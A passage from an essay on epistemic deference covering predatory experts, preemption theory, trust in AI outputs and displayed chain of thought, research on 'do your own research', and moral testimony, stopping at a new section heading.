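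Lackey calls someone like Nassar a predatory expert, because he used his authority as a cover for abuse within the field of his expertise. In *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*, she raises this problem for the newer versions of preemption as well as the original. Hexsel explains Lackey's argument with another of Lackey's examples, a gynaecologist who assaulted thousands of patients over 30 years. A patient is alarmed by what he is doing, and he assures her that it is standard practice. Whether a procedure is standard is a medical question, so on the preemption view her doubts no longer count. She has to believe that it is standard and therefore, it seems, that he isn't assaulting her.

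That last step doesn't follow. A doctor is an authority on which procedures are standard but not on whether his patient agrees to one, and a standard examination is an assault if he does it against her will. She can tell him to stop without first deciding whether to believe him. This matters a great deal in practice, but Lackey still has a good objection, since patients often agree to an examination only because they believe what the doctor told them about it.

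Jäger answers that predatory experts are real experts but not real authorities. He adds a condition to his definition, requiring an authority to reliably use her abilities to help people learn what they want to know. Nassar probably knew which treatments were appropriate, but he systematically misled his patients about them. The condition describes Nassar's wrong very well, but it would not have helped his patients, because they had no way of knowing that he failed it. It doesn't help Grundmann either, because he holds that a layperson needs only good, fallible reasons for thinking someone an expert, and Nassar's patients had those.

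Hexsel considers two versions of the gynaecologist's case. In the first, the assault begins before the doctor says anything. By the time he assures the patient that the procedure is standard, she already has reason to think he is assaulting her, so she has no good reason to think he believes what he says. The preemption rule applies only when she has learned what an authority really thinks, so it doesn't apply here. In the second version, he reassures her first. Hexsel says she can then reason that he would call the procedure standard whether or not he was assaulting her ("he would say that anyway"), so his saying so is no evidence either way. This reasoning takes only logic and common knowledge of how abusers behave.

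His analysis of the first version depends on the doctor not having told the patient anything yet. But Jäger points out that Nassar misled patients even when he said nothing false, because by carrying out an examination he implied that it was appropriate. If so, the doctor begins assuring the patient as soon as the examination starts, and she has no chance to form her doubts before then.

The reasoning in the second version is sound, but a patient could apply it to every honest doctor too. It shows that a doctor's word can't settle whether he is an abuser, so she has to decide from other evidence. Preemption may exclude much of what troubled Nassar's patients, such as a feeling that an injured back shouldn't need this sort of examination. A patient whose doctor locks the door or tells her to keep the visit secret is in a better position to judge, because what she has noticed isn't medical.

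Lackey's objection is strongest for patients who went back many times. Suppose one doctor in 1,000 is an abuser, and that at each visit the patient notices something slightly odd that is twice as likely if her doctor is one. After one visit, the chance that he is an abuser is only 0.2%. After ten visits, if the signs are independent, it is about 51%. If she sets each doubt aside when he reassures her, her estimate stays at 0.1%.

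A preemptionist can reply that the signs aren't independent. If an unfamiliar but proper examination feels wrong once, it will probably feel wrong every time, so ten such feelings are little more evidence than one. That is true, and it is why the patient needs to hear from other people. Another doctor could tell her that the examination has no medical purpose, and other patients could tell her that they were uneasy too. Preemption allows her to use what they say, but it gives her less reason to ask them, because she thinks her doctor has already settled the matter. Lackey also notes that someone who has relied entirely on one authority and then rejects him lacks much of the evidence she would have gathered if she had kept asking.

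Weighing the evidence might not have saved many of Larry Nassar's patients. They were young, they knew little medicine, and nearly every adult they trusted seemed to trust him. Justia's legal column *Larry Nassar and the Milgram Experiment* (2018) contrasts them with Kyle Stephens, whom he molested when she was a child and who knew him as a family friend rather than a physician. The column treats this difference as a clue to how he could abuse so many with impunity.

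### Advisers who can explain themselves

Lackey prefers advisers to authorities, and she thinks advisers should be able to answer questions about what they say. She describes Matilda, an oncologist who was away when a patient's test results arrived. A competent colleague, Nancy, has told her only that the diagnosis is pancreatic cancer. Matilda knows that the patient has cancer, but Lackey thinks she shouldn't just announce it to him as his specialist, because she couldn't answer any questions about the basis for the diagnosis. On the authority model, she could properly answer such questions with "because I said so".

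Lackey thinks this also makes it easier to choose between experts who disagree. You may be unable to tell which of them is right, but you can tell which explains the subject more clearly, listens better and is more open-minded. These are good qualities in an honest expert, but a dishonest one can imitate them. One of Nassar's victims said he had been "like a knight in shining armor" to her. It is safer to ask an expert for explanations that someone else can check.

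### When the authority is a machine

A clear explanation is also weak evidence when it comes from a machine. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that some AI systems may count as epistemic authorities, because in narrow fields such as reading medical scans they can be more reliable than the people who use them. He calls the extension of preemption to such systems AI preemptionism, and thinks the standard objections apply to it with greater force:

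- *Uncritical deference*: users see a system's impressive record but not how it reaches its results, so they may assume that it has already considered everything they know.
- *Entrenchment*: software can also select what people read and see, which makes a distorted picture harder to notice. Lange adds that such systems don't show the hesitation and inconsistency that give human experts away.
- *Loss of one's own grounds*: a doctor who abandons her own reading of a scan for an unexplained output ends up with neither her reasons nor the system's.

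He therefore recommends a total evidence view of AI. In practice, users should defer unless one of four conditions gives them reason to withhold deference or think again. A preemptionist could accept all four conditions.

| Lange's condition | What it means | How a preemptionist can allow for it |
|---|---|---|
| Domain mismatch | The question lies outside the field in which the system has proved reliable | An authority preempts reasons only within its own field |
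| Reliability undermining | There is evidence of systematic bias or repeated errors | This is evidence about the source, not the subject |
| Conflicting authority | A comparably reliable person or system disagrees | Disagreement among experts is a legitimate reason for doubt |
| Novel evidence | The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider | Authorities preempt only reasons they have already considered |

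A preemptionist would therefore probably answer that Lange has described preemption with its proper limits. Under Lange's rule, if none of the conditions holds, the user should defer, and her own reasons play no further role. A preemptionist would add that the objections mostly concern people who trust a system more than its record justifies, which is a mistake on any view. Patients also accept unexplained verdicts from doctors every day, and those verdicts may still be reliable.

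Lange replies that a radiologist can't tell when a system has missed something unless she still reads scans herself, and that she will gradually lose the ability if she stops. He thinks his account gives her a reason to keep practising. Preemptionism allows this but makes it look optional. One sensible arrangement would be for her to write down her opinion before she sees the system's.

The condition about conflicting authorities needs care when the authorities are two systems that learned from similar data. They may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is much less reassuring than agreement between two independent doctors.

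In October 2025 Lange thought that few AI systems met the requirements for this kind of authority. He said some medical imaging systems came close, if they had undergone rigorous clinical testing and doctors could question odd results. His remark that AI systems show no hesitation or accessible reasoning fits an image classifier better than a modern chatbot. Many chatbots now generate intermediate text, called a "chain of thought", to help them work out an answer. Users may see this text or a summary of it, and in it the model can appear to doubt and correct itself.

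Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that showing users a model's chain of thought encourages them to defer for bad reasons. Studies have found that the chain of thought doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer. But it reads like a person thinking, so users may credit the system with understanding and rely on it outside the tasks it does well. Lack and colleagues accept that a chain of thought can make answers more accurate, but they want to discourage developers from asking models to give users reasons for their outputs.

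If they are right, a chatbot would pass Lackey's test for a good adviser too easily, because it always has an answer to the next question. The user would do better to ask what the system has proved able to do. Lack and colleagues say that people learn how far to trust a coffee machine by noticing how often the coffee is ready on time. Users have a harder time keeping such a record for a chatbot, because they often never find out whether its answer was right. Lack and colleagues report that fewer than 1% of people who see one of Google's AI summaries click through to check the source, though many of those searches may have been too trivial to need checking.

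Lack and colleagues call their evidence that such misconceptions drive deference anecdotal, and they say that displayed reasoning doesn't necessarily increase deference. They cite earlier research suggesting that even an explanation with random content can increase trust in a system. To test whether the chain of thought has a similar effect, researchers would have to show people the same answers with and without it, and count right and wrong answers separately.

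Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, of which 900 are right. Users who see only the answers accept 80% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones. Users who also see the reasoning accept 95% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones. Showing the reasoning would then give users 135 more true beliefs and 30 more false ones. They would be worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, but better off overall unless a false belief did more than 4.5 times as much harm as a true one did good. It probably wouldn't for general knowledge, but it easily could for the dose of a dangerous drug.

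## "Do your own research": how accurate is thinking for oneself?

Someone who refuses to take an expert's word still has to decide what to believe. Suppose a health agency advises a man to get a vaccine. He doesn't trust the agency, so he spends several evenings online reading articles for and against the vaccine, watching videos and looking up studies. He concludes that the vaccine is more dangerous than the disease and tells his friends to do their own research.

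The same method leads other people to the opposite conclusion. *Trusted Sources of COVID-19 Vaccine Information among Hesitant Adopters* quotes Americans who had doubts about the vaccine but got it anyway. One of them "used Google to find trustworthy news sources" and chose a vaccine that way.

In *Do Your Own Research*, Ballantyne, Celniker and Dunning (2022) trace the slogan to Bill Cooper, an American conspiracy theorist who believed that President Kennedy's driver shot him with a weapon made by aliens. Cooper told his audience to "believe nothing until you can prove it with your own research". The idea has older and more respectable sources, including Descartes and the Royal Society, whose motto means "take nobody's word for it". Ballantyne and colleagues treat the slogan mainly as a method for answering questions without depending on other people's answers, but add that people also use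 it in arguments to avoid producing evidence.

The slogan "do your own research" conflates three activities. A man who wonders whether a vaccine is safe could weigh the studies himself. He could instead decide whether to believe a health agency or a website that contradicts it. Or he could learn how the experts reason, for example by finding out how a vaccine trial works, without using what he learns to overrule them.

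### Judging the question

In *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?* (2005), the philosopher Michael Huemer compares three policies for an ordinary person who faces a public dispute on which many experts have published:

- *Credulity*: find out what most of the experts believe, and believe it.
- *Scepticism*: give up on finding the answer and suspend judgment.
- *Critical thinking*: collect the arguments from all sides and assess them yourself, giving no weight to the fact that an expert accepts a conclusion.

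Huemer assumes that this person prefers a true belief to no belief, and no belief to a false one. He then compares the policies to measuring devices. If you could use only one of two devices, one right 80% of the time and the other 60%, you would never choose the worse one. He thinks this holds even if the worse device is your own mind.

When experts agree, a critical thinker who reaches the same conclusion has gained nothing over simply believing them. If she disagrees with them, she is probably wrong, and if she stays undecided, she has probably missed a truth. This holds even if no single expert is more accurate than she is. Suppose that she and each of 101 experts are right 60% of the time on some kind of yes-or-no question. If the experts judged independently, their majority would be right about 98% of the time. Real experts share textbooks and data, so their majority would be right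 less often, but its accuracy would fall to 60% only if they all made the same mistakes.

If the experts disagree, Huemer recommends suspending judgment, because she probably can't settle a question that they can't. Suspending judgment is less helpful to the man with the letter, who must still decide whether to have the injection.

Huemer argues that combining the experts' opinions with one's own would bring only a tiny gain, and that people give their own impressions too much weight. The example of the patient with the rash supports this, since the patient gained little by weighing his own judgment correctly and lost a great deal by overrating it.

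Huemer also thinks the usual advice to students is inconsistent. Suppose a sincere undergraduate who has passed a critical thinking course tells you he has studied moral statements and concluded that they are neither true nor false. Hardly anyone would adopt this view on his word. But if his method is too unreliable for you to accept his conclusion, Huemer can't see why it is reliable enough for him. A defender of critical thinking may say that the student has seen the arguments and you haven't, but that helps him only if he is good at judging such arguments, which is what you doubted.

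If Huemer's readers practise credulity and defer to experts, it seems they must reject his conclusion, because most philosophers recommend critical thinking. He answers that he is writing for those philosophers, who have to assess his argument on its merits before anyone can defer to them.

He allows some exceptions. Nobody has published on most personal decisions, so people have to think those through for themselves. A layperson may also do better than experts who are too biased to assess the arguments properly, but she needs evidence that they are more biased than ordinary people, since anyone might be biased. The man with the letter would probably claim this exception. If the agency's advisers had taken money from the manufacturer, that would be some evidence for him. But he distrusted the agency before he began reading, so he has reason to suspect himself of bias too.

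Grundmann argues against a broader rule, the Principle of Unrestricted Critical Thinking. It says that when you rationally consider whether something is true, "you must never stop using your own reasons". People can accept this rule and still give experts a great deal of weight, as they would on the total evidence view. Grundmann would add an exception for cases where an authority's view preempts your own reasons.

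He illustrates the problem with numbers. An authority has a credence of 55% in some claim, and a layperson has a credence of 10%. She regards the authority as twice as trustworthy as herself, so she takes a weighted average:

(2 × 0.55 + 0.10) / 3 = 0.40.

She now thinks the claim is probably false, although the authority thinks it is probably true. The example shows that the principle can lead a layperson to disagree with an expert, but not that she is worse off for disagreeing. If the authority were only twice as trustworthy, 40% might be a sensible estimate. In real cases, the problem is more likely to be the weights. Someone who gives all the world's vaccine researchers only twice the weight he gives his own evenings of reading online seriously overestimates how much he knows.

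Ballantyne and colleagues explain that this mistake is easy to make because beginners usually lack "scaffolding" and don't notice. Scaffolding is what makes people competent researchers, and it includes training, tools and correction by others. If a beginner watches five videos that all warn against a vaccine, he may think he has sampled the available knowledge, but the site recommended them because he had watched similar ones.

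In one experiment, Carmen Sanchez and David Dunning asked people to diagnose imaginary patients from symptoms that were helpful but not conclusive. The participants were cautious at first, but after a few diagnoses their confidence rose far above their accuracy. Sanchez and Dunning called this pattern the "beginner's bubble".

Doing more research doesn't always lead people to the right answer. Pierre Wantzel proved in the nineteenth century that some angles can't be divided into three equal parts with only a compass and an unmarked straightedge. Amateurs have since spent decades on supposed solutions and on trying to persuade mathematicians that Wantzel was wrong.

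Levy (2022), in *Do your own research!*, adds that a layperson who reaches the right answer this way may still not know it, because she will have met many objections she can't answer, and these may defeat her justification. He also thinks people underestimate how narrow expertise is, and that a cognitive neuroscientist, for example, may be unable to assess a claim about how the brain develops. The case against judging for oneself is therefore strong on questions where experts agree, and it applies to educated people as well as to the man with the letter.

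### Judging the sources

Anand Vaidya (2013), in *Epistemic Responsibility and Critical Thinking*, objects that nobody can follow Huemer's policy of credulity without thinking critically. Experts are seldom polled, so a layperson has to work out who they are and what most of them believe, and Vaidya says this counts as critical thinking on most reasonable accounts. He is right about the ordinary meaning of the phrase, but Huemer uses it to mean assessing arguments on their merits, and someone can compare qualifications without doing that. Vaidya's objection therefore shows that laypeople have to judge sources, but it leaves Huemer's case against judging the question themselves mostly intact.

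Vaidya also doubts that disputes about values, such as gun control, are enough like medical questions for the same rule to apply. He thinks citizens should reach public decisions by rational assent, which would be a reason to think for oneself even if one were often wrong.

Levy says laypeople should do "shallow research", which means reading reliable sources written for non-experts to find out whom to defer to. Someone who comes across David Irving's denial of the Holocaust can read a book by the historian Richard Evans and the Wikipedia article on Irving, and doesn't need to search the archives in Berlin. But this reader assumes that mainstream sources report the facts correctly, and the man with the letter doesn't.

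He might get further by asking whether a doctor whose videos he finds persuasive has put her arguments to other specialists, and how they responded. Grundmann applies this test to Peter Duesberg, a famous molecular biologist who denied that HIV causes AIDS. Duesberg influenced the South African government, which failed to provide antiretroviral drugs, and hundreds of thousands of people died as a result. He had argued his case in *Science*, *Nature* and the *Lancet*, and anyone could learn, without knowing any virology, that his colleagues had considered his arguments and rejected them.

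UNC's *Playing the Expert* (2023) suggests that many people who think they are judging the question are judging sources without realising it. They pick an expert from a lay impression and then repeat that expert's arguments as if they were their own, which the essay calls "epistemic cosplay". Someone who noticed he was doing this could at least choose his expert more carefully.

### Searching online to check a story

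People often check a source by searching to see whether others report the same thing. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, tested this practice in five experiments with Americans between late 2019 and late 2021. Each day they selected the most popular recent articles from mainstream and low-quality news sites. Professional fact-checkers, usually five per article, rated each one as true, false or misleading, or impossible to determine, and the researchers used the most common rating.

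In the first experiment, 3,006 people each received three articles within 48 hours of publication, and the researchers encouraged a randomly chosen group to search online before rating the articles. In the next three experiments, people rated an article, searched, and rated it again. The fifth, with 1,677 participants, required one group to search with Google and used a browser extension to record the results they saw. The table gives the percentage-point change in how often people rated a story as true.

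| Experiment | False or misleading stories | True stories |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Searchers compared with non-searchers | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2. Same people before and after searching | +7.1 | +2.1 (not significant) |
| 3. As 2, with the same articles 3 to 6 months later | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4. As 2, with COVID-19 stories, June 2020 | +6.7 | +3.0 (not significant) |
| 5. Searchers compared with non-searchers, searches recorded | +10.7 | +15.0 |

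In every experiment, searching made people more likely to believe false stories. In the second, 17.6% of those who had correctly called a story false changed their answer to true, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called one true changed their answer to false.

Searching also increased belief in true stories, so its overall effect depends on what people look up. If someone checked 50 true stories and 50 false ones, the first experiment's results suggest that searching would lead her to believe about 3.6 more true stories and 2.9 more false ones. Based on the second experiment, she would believe about one more true story and 3.6 more false ones. Someone who mostly checks doubtful claims about vaccines could easily do worse.

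The fifth experiment suggests that poor search results may explain the effect. Among people searching about a false story, 38% saw at least one unreliable news site in their results, compared with 15% of those searching about a true one. The effect on belief appeared among people who got at least a tenth of their links from unreliable news sites. Those who saw only very reliable sites were neither more nor less likely to believe a false story than people who hadn't searched. Aslett and colleagues say this doesn't prove that poor results caused the false beliefs, since participants chose their own search terms and those who got poor results may have differed in other ways.

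The search terms made a large difference. When people pasted in the headline or web address of a false article, 77% of searches returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. One article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine". Of the searches that included "engineered", 63% returned an unreliable site, while none of those that used "famine" without it did. Reliable publishers had no reason to use the phrase, so searching for it mostly returned sites that had spread the story.

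These results call for some caution. Participants checked articles that the researchers chose, and might have done better with stories they wanted to check. The fact-checkers often disagreed, scoring 0.42 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. When the researchers kept only the false stories whose verdict would have stayed the same if one fact-checker had changed their mind, the effect was in the same direction but was no longer statistically significant in two of four experiments. The experiments also ended before Google began putting AI summaries above its search results.

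A smaller study, *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* (2023), found the opposite effect. Its 104 participants watched misleading videos and then searched the internet, and their average rating of the videos' credibility fell from 2.2 to 1.9. These viewers already had doubts about the videos, which may have affected what they searched for. Aslett's participants saw popular news stories, and in the first experiment about three in ten of those who didn't search believed the false ones.

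These experiments count against judging sources by typing in a claim and seeing whether other sites repeat it. Participants got little guidance, so the results don't show that people would fail if someone taught them to find out who runs a site or what specialists say about it.

### Who supports the slogan?

*Support for “doing your own research” is associated with COVID-19 misperceptions* (Chinn and Hasell, 2023) uses YouGov surveys of the same American adults in December 2020 and March 2021. The main analysis covers 921 of them. Respondents rated three statements about research from 1 to 7, including "I prefer to do my own research rather than rely on experts and intellectuals".

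People who agreed more with statements supporting "do your own research" trusted scientific institutions less and had less accurate beliefs about COVID-19, even after Chinn and Hasell controlled for the same people's answers three months earlier. The differences were small. People who scored four points higher on support for the slogan scored about 0.35 lower on a seven-point scale of trust and 0.19 lower on a five-point scale of accuracy. Support explained only about 1% of the variation in each.

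The survey can't show that the slogan caused any of this. Chinn and Hasell measured support for it in March, at the same time as trust and beliefs. Someone who lost faith in scientists over the winter may have warmed to the slogan afterwards, or anger at a lockdown may have produced both changes. The December answers rule out only differences that already existed then. Chinn told The Badger Herald, a student newspaper, that the findings were associations, not causal relationships. Two of the three statements also compare one's own research favourably with the views of experts, so it is unsurprising that people who agreed with them trusted scientists less.

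The survey also did not measure whether anyone had done any research. In *During pandemic, proponents of 'doing your own research' believed more COVID misinformation* (2023), a university press release, Chinn says that support for the slogan is "really not associated with much information seeking". But Levy cites studies of online groups that take research very seriously. Some groups opposed to mask rules told members to analyse county infection figures themselves and held tutorials on how to do it. Both could be right if most people who like the slogan do little research and a committed few do a great deal. In that case, the survey is evidence about an attitude to experts, but provides little evidence about how accurate the committed few are.

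### Learning how the experts reason

Levy thinks that people should keep reading about expert subjects, but with the aim of understanding them. He compares this to a school experiment on Hooke's law, which relates the stretch of a spring to the force on it. Pupils often get the wrong result, but they and their teacher assume that somebody made a mistake, not that the law is false. The pupils may still learn how the law works. Levy calls this exploratory inquiry, and recommends that laypeople treat a clash between their own findings and the experts' view in much the same way.

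Grundmann gives an amateur mathematician similar advice. She should believe a theorem because mathematicians have proved it, and try to prove it herself as an exercise. If her proofs regularly reach the results she already accepts, she is beginning to understand why they are true, and she can measure her progress. He points out that without people who do this, there would eventually be no experts left to believe.

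Levy doesn't think laypeople should ignore every clash with the official account. If many different attempts to confirm the account fail, the failures begin to count against it, and they count more on questions that laypeople can investigate than on string theory. Laypeople have also contributed to science by learning its methods. AIDS activists, for example, learned enough virology for researchers to take them seriously, and they helped make research cover a wider range of patients.

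Exploratory inquiry has its own risk, because people can't be sure how much weight they are giving to the experts' view. Someone who starts reading to understand a vaccine may end up rejecting it without noticing when her purpose changed. But neither the search experiments nor the survey tested people who were reading to understand, so they are not evidence against exploratory inquiry.

The man with the letter could use this kind of reading to make sense of what he found online. Suppose one person in 10,000 develops a certain illness in any given month, and a million people get the vaccine. About 100 of them will fall ill within a month of the injection even if the vaccine is harmless, and some will post about it. He should therefore expect to find sincere stories of illness whether or not the vaccine is safe. Researchers look instead at whether vaccinated people fall ill more often than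 similar unvaccinated people. Once he understands that, he can see why the stories did not persuade the agency.

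## Eleanor and the ethics of meat: what is lost by taking an answer on trust?

Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat, but she has recently realised that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking them through, she asks a friend she knows to be trustworthy and usually right. The friend says that eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor believes her. The philosopher Alison Hills gave this example in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), where she argued that adults who can think about moral questions for themselves have strong reasons to do so.

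Many people feel that Eleanor has done something wrong, or at least odd, but it is hard to say what. Unlike the man who researched vaccines online, she didn't trust herself too much. Suppose that eating meat is wrong and that her friend judges such questions well. Then Eleanor's belief is true and well supported, and most philosophers would say that she knows it. If the friend had told her that pigs feel pain, nobody would expect her to check.

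The usual complaint is that Eleanor should have made up her own mind. Denying that there are moral truths doesn't support this complaint. It would mean that her friend had no knowledge to pass on, but also that Eleanor shouldn't make moral judgments at all.

### What Eleanor can't do

Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, answers that Eleanor lacks understanding, because her friend gave her a verdict without the reasons for it. On this account, understanding why something is wrong consists of several abilities. Suppose that eating meat is wrong because farming makes animals suffer for the sake of a pleasure that people could do without. Someone who understands this can:

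- follow that explanation when somebody else gives it, and give it in her own words;
- conclude from the facts about farms that eating meat is wrong, and name the right facts if she starts from the conclusion;
- do the same in similar cases, such as eggs from caged hens.

Eleanor can't do most of this yet. If her cousin offers her venison from a deer killed by a car, she will have to ring her friend again. Her friend can't teach her to judge such cases just by telling her how, because it takes practice, like riding a bicycle. But her friend could help by explaining her own reasons, and Hills doesn't object to that kind of advice.

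Hills also thinks these abilities affect the worth of what a person does. Kant compared two shopkeepers who give their customers the right change, one because it is his duty and the other because honesty is good for business. Hills adds a shopkeeper who gives the right change only because somebody told him it was right. His motives may be good, but he does not act for the reasons that make his action right. Hills concludes that his action is right but not morally worthy, and she would say the same of Eleanor's giving up meat. Hills says that a virtuous person is her own moral compass, and *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* takes its title from that phrase.

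The loss matters more when the decision is more serious. In an example from *Cognitivism about Moral Judgement* (Hills 2015), a seriously ill friend asks you to help her kill herself, and you ask your parish priest, whom you rightly admire, what to do. If he says that it is all right to help her and you do it on his word, you may act rightly, but you have no idea why it was right.

Julia Markovits disputes the point about moral worth. She argues that a patient who takes a medicine because her doctor recommends it acts on a good reason. Hills replies that we still need to distinguish the doctor, who responds to facts about the drug, from the patient, who responds to the doctor. Both points seem right. Eleanor deserves some credit for giving up a pleasure because she wants to do the right thing, unlike the shopkeeper who is honest for profit. But she isn't responding to the reasons against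 eating meat, since she would have given up potatoes too if her friend had said that eating them was wrong.

Hills concedes that deferring is sometimes the best a person can do, and concludes that it is usually less than ideal rather than always unacceptable. *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013) points out that testimony shouldn't be disregarded just because it gives you only knowledge. If Eleanor had ignored her friend and thought no more about meat, she would have had neither knowledge nor understanding.

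### Are moral experts only harder to find?

*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) denies that there is any general problem with believing people about morality. Sliwa thinks Eleanor's mistake was to rely on one person's word about a controversial question. If distinguished experts disagree about whether a painting is a genuine Monet, you can't settle the matter by believing one of them. Similarly, Eleanor knows that her friend is usually right, but other people who are usually right think that eating meat is fine. If she had asked one of them, she would have come to the opposite belief.

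Other cases seem odd for different reasons. Sliwa imagines a man who sees a child drowning and phones a friend to ask whether saving her is worth ruining his new suit. His ignorance is shocking, but given that he doesn't know, he is right to phone. Sliwa also suggests that Eleanor may be a self-conscious teenager who wants to know what her friends think so that she can fit in, in which case she isn't asking for moral advice.

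Ordinary requests for moral advice rarely trouble anyone. In one of Sliwa's examples, Tom and Sara are planning a wedding, and Sara's parents, who are poorer than Tom's, have offered less than half the cost. The couple ask a friend whose judgment they trust whether it would be fair to ask Tom's parents for more. They would save money if the answer were yes, so the longer they think about it, the more excuses they will probably find for asking. They do better to accept the friend's verdict than to keep deliberating.

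People also differ in skill. Sliwa compares recognising unfairness with reading an X-ray, which takes practice. The philosopher Karen Jones describes Peter, who opposes sexism but is bad at spotting all but the crudest examples. She thinks he should believe the women who tell him that a man is sexist, even when he can't see why. Jones and Schroeter later observe, in *Co-deliberation, Joint Decision, and Testimony about Reasons* (2014), that people are less troubled by someone who accepts on another's word that an action is wrong because it is unjust than by someone who accepts only that it is wrong.

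If Sliwa is right, moral deference differs from other deference mainly in how hard it is to find someone reliable. Hills replies that Eleanor doesn't need an expert on everything, only someone who is right about this question. Doubts about reliability also apply to Eleanor's own judgment. People who refuse to defer also think they ought to work the question out for themselves, besides doubting that the other person is right.

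People do think this, but they may be mistaken. In the wedding case, Tom and Sara understand the verdict no better than Eleanor understands hers, and hardly anyone minds. But they expect to marry only once, while Eleanor will face her question at every meal and in many new forms. So it seems that her lack of understanding is a real loss, but that its importance depends on how often she will need that understanding. Sreenivasan (2023) goes further and argues that in the basic case, where someone else knows the right thing for you to do and you don't, there is no good objection to taking their advice.

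Sliwa also came to dispute Hills's account of understanding. In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, she defines moral understanding as the ability to know right from wrong, and criticises Hills for leaving out what people learn from their own experience. A woman who grew up beside a slaughterhouse might recognise cruelty to animals more reliably than a philosopher, even if she explains it badly.

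### Ideals of thinking for oneself

If what Eleanor lacks is understanding, the same question arises about subjects outside morality. Kant's 1784 essay on enlightenment, the best-known call to think for oneself, applies to all of them. In it he told readers to have the courage to use their own understanding. He complained that people let a book understand things for them, a pastor act as their conscience and a doctor choose their diet, and he blamed laziness and cowardice. Nearly 30 scholars from Princeton, Harvard and Yale gave new students similar advice in an open letter, which Matheson and Lougheed describe in the *Introduction* to their collection on epistemic autonomy.

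Kant's complaint fits someone who could judge for himself but doesn't dare to. It fits less well with the man with the rash, who deferred because his doctor was better at diagnosing rashes.

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that a person who can't answer the objections to his opinion holds it as a prejudice, even if it is true. Mill thought he should hear those objections from people who believe them. He allowed an exception for mathematics, where all the arguments are on one side. His point applies well to Eleanor, who has never had to answer a thoughtful person who eats meat.

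Dellsén doubts that Mill's argument can explain in general why people should think for themselves. The argument works only if independent thinking produces disagreement and disagreement leads people to the truth. But a community can be evenly split even if only two members think for themselves and everyone else follows one or the other. Disagreement can also waste effort. In the late nineteenth century, German scientists who studied vision divided into followers of Hermann von Helmholtz and of Ewald Hering, who disagreed about whether the eye has three or four kinds of colour receptor, among other things. Outsiders proposed compromises that neither side took seriously, and the dispute dragged on into the 1920s. Mill could fairly reply that people who refuse to consider a compromise are not following his advice.

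Neither Kant nor Mill wanted people to refuse to take anyone's word for anything. Matheson, in *The Virtue of Epistemic Autonomy*, calls a person who does this the Maverick and describes his life as intellectually unhealthy. Elizabeth Fricker had made a similar argument in 2006. A superior being with the time and ability to find out everything for herself might be better off relying on nobody, because other people's lies and mistakes couldn't mislead her, but human beings who tried it would know very little. It also isn't rational to reject someone's word when you know she is better placed to judge.

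Fricker does think that dependence has a drawback, and an example from Matheson's *Why Think for Yourself?* illustrates it. Bill believes that butter is healthier than margarine because a reliable person told him so. He then learns that a certain group of studies was badly flawed. His informant relied on those studies, but Bill doesn't know that, so he can't tell that he has lost his reason for the belief.

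C. Thi Nguyen asks how people can choose experts in fields they don't understand. You can judge some experts by results, as you judge a mechanic by whether the car runs. In other fields, experts you already accept can vouch for those in neighbouring fields. Nguyen calls fields where neither test works "cognitive islands", because only an expert there can recognise another. If morality is one of them, Eleanor had to rely on her own moral judgment when she chose to trust her friend. Someone who began with bad moral views would tend to choose bad advisers, who would make those views worse.

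Nobody can check every expert, so part of being autonomous must be deciding whom to trust about what. Nguyen calls this meta-autonomy. Matheson likewise tells the Templeton Foundation that he thinks of autonomy as "being a good executive manager of your inquiry". For example, you may learn something by trying to mend a leaking tap, but if it keeps leaking, it is better to call a plumber.

### Which benefits are worth a loss of accuracy?

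Thinking for oneself is easy to recommend when it is the best way to get the right answer. But on many questions it makes people less accurate, as the experiments with online searches suggested, and not all the benefits that philosophers claim for it outweigh the loss of accuracy.

Understanding why something is so does not require rejecting another person's answer, at least not directly. In one of Matheson's cases, Luna's friend Cora, a chemist, tells her the molecular formula of caffeine. Luna could try to work it out from measurements, but she would probably get them wrong. If she then believed her own wrong answer, she would not understand it, because on Hills's account nobody can understand why something is so if it isn't. She could learn how chemists derive the formula without rejecting Cora's answer. In a similar example from Dellsén, a teacher shows a student how the number of people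 each COVID-19 patient infects depends on how many are still susceptible. The student may come to see how the spread works without ever asking whether the teacher is right.

When experts disagree, a student may not reach an answer she is entitled to believe, but she can still understand the question. Matheson's example is Pam, who spends a summer reading about what makes someone the same person over time. Eleanor could study the ethics of meat in a similar way. According to Dishaw, in *The Object of Moral Understanding*, moral understanding can consist in seeing how a fact supports or counts against an action. Eleanor could see that the suffering of pigs counts against eating bacon before deciding whether eating meat is wrong overall.

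Another claimed benefit is a better character. Matheson's Carl wants to understand climate change, but he is poor at statistics and can't see how the data support climate scientists' conclusions. Matheson thinks this failure may teach Carl intellectual humility. But it can do so only if Carl recognises it as a failure, which he does because he still believes the scientists. If he trusted himself instead, he would think he had found a flaw in their work.

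People also value having beliefs that are their own. In one of Sliwa's examples, Maria has no confidence in herself and lets her husband make all her moral decisions. She has lost something important because she has stopped deciding whom to trust and about what, not because she failed to reason out each decision. She could start doing so again while still deferring to many people. A man who insists on calculating his own dose of insulin, so that the decision is his, gains nothing worth the risk.

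Being answerable for a belief matters more when the belief makes demands on other people. If Eleanor tells her brother that he is doing wrong by eating lamb, he can reasonably ask why, and "my friend says so" is a poor answer to someone you are blaming. She owes him a reason or a little less certainty. But answerability doesn't always require working out the answer yourself. A doctor who can't explain the chemistry of a blood test can answer for relying on it by showing how often it is right, and she would be failing her patient if she ignored a reliable test because she couldn't explain it.

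Understanding, character, ownership and answerability are worth having, but none of them gives Eleanor or Luna a reason to prefer her own answer to a better one. Benefit to others is different, because a group can become more accurate even when some of its members become less accurate.

### Eleven judges

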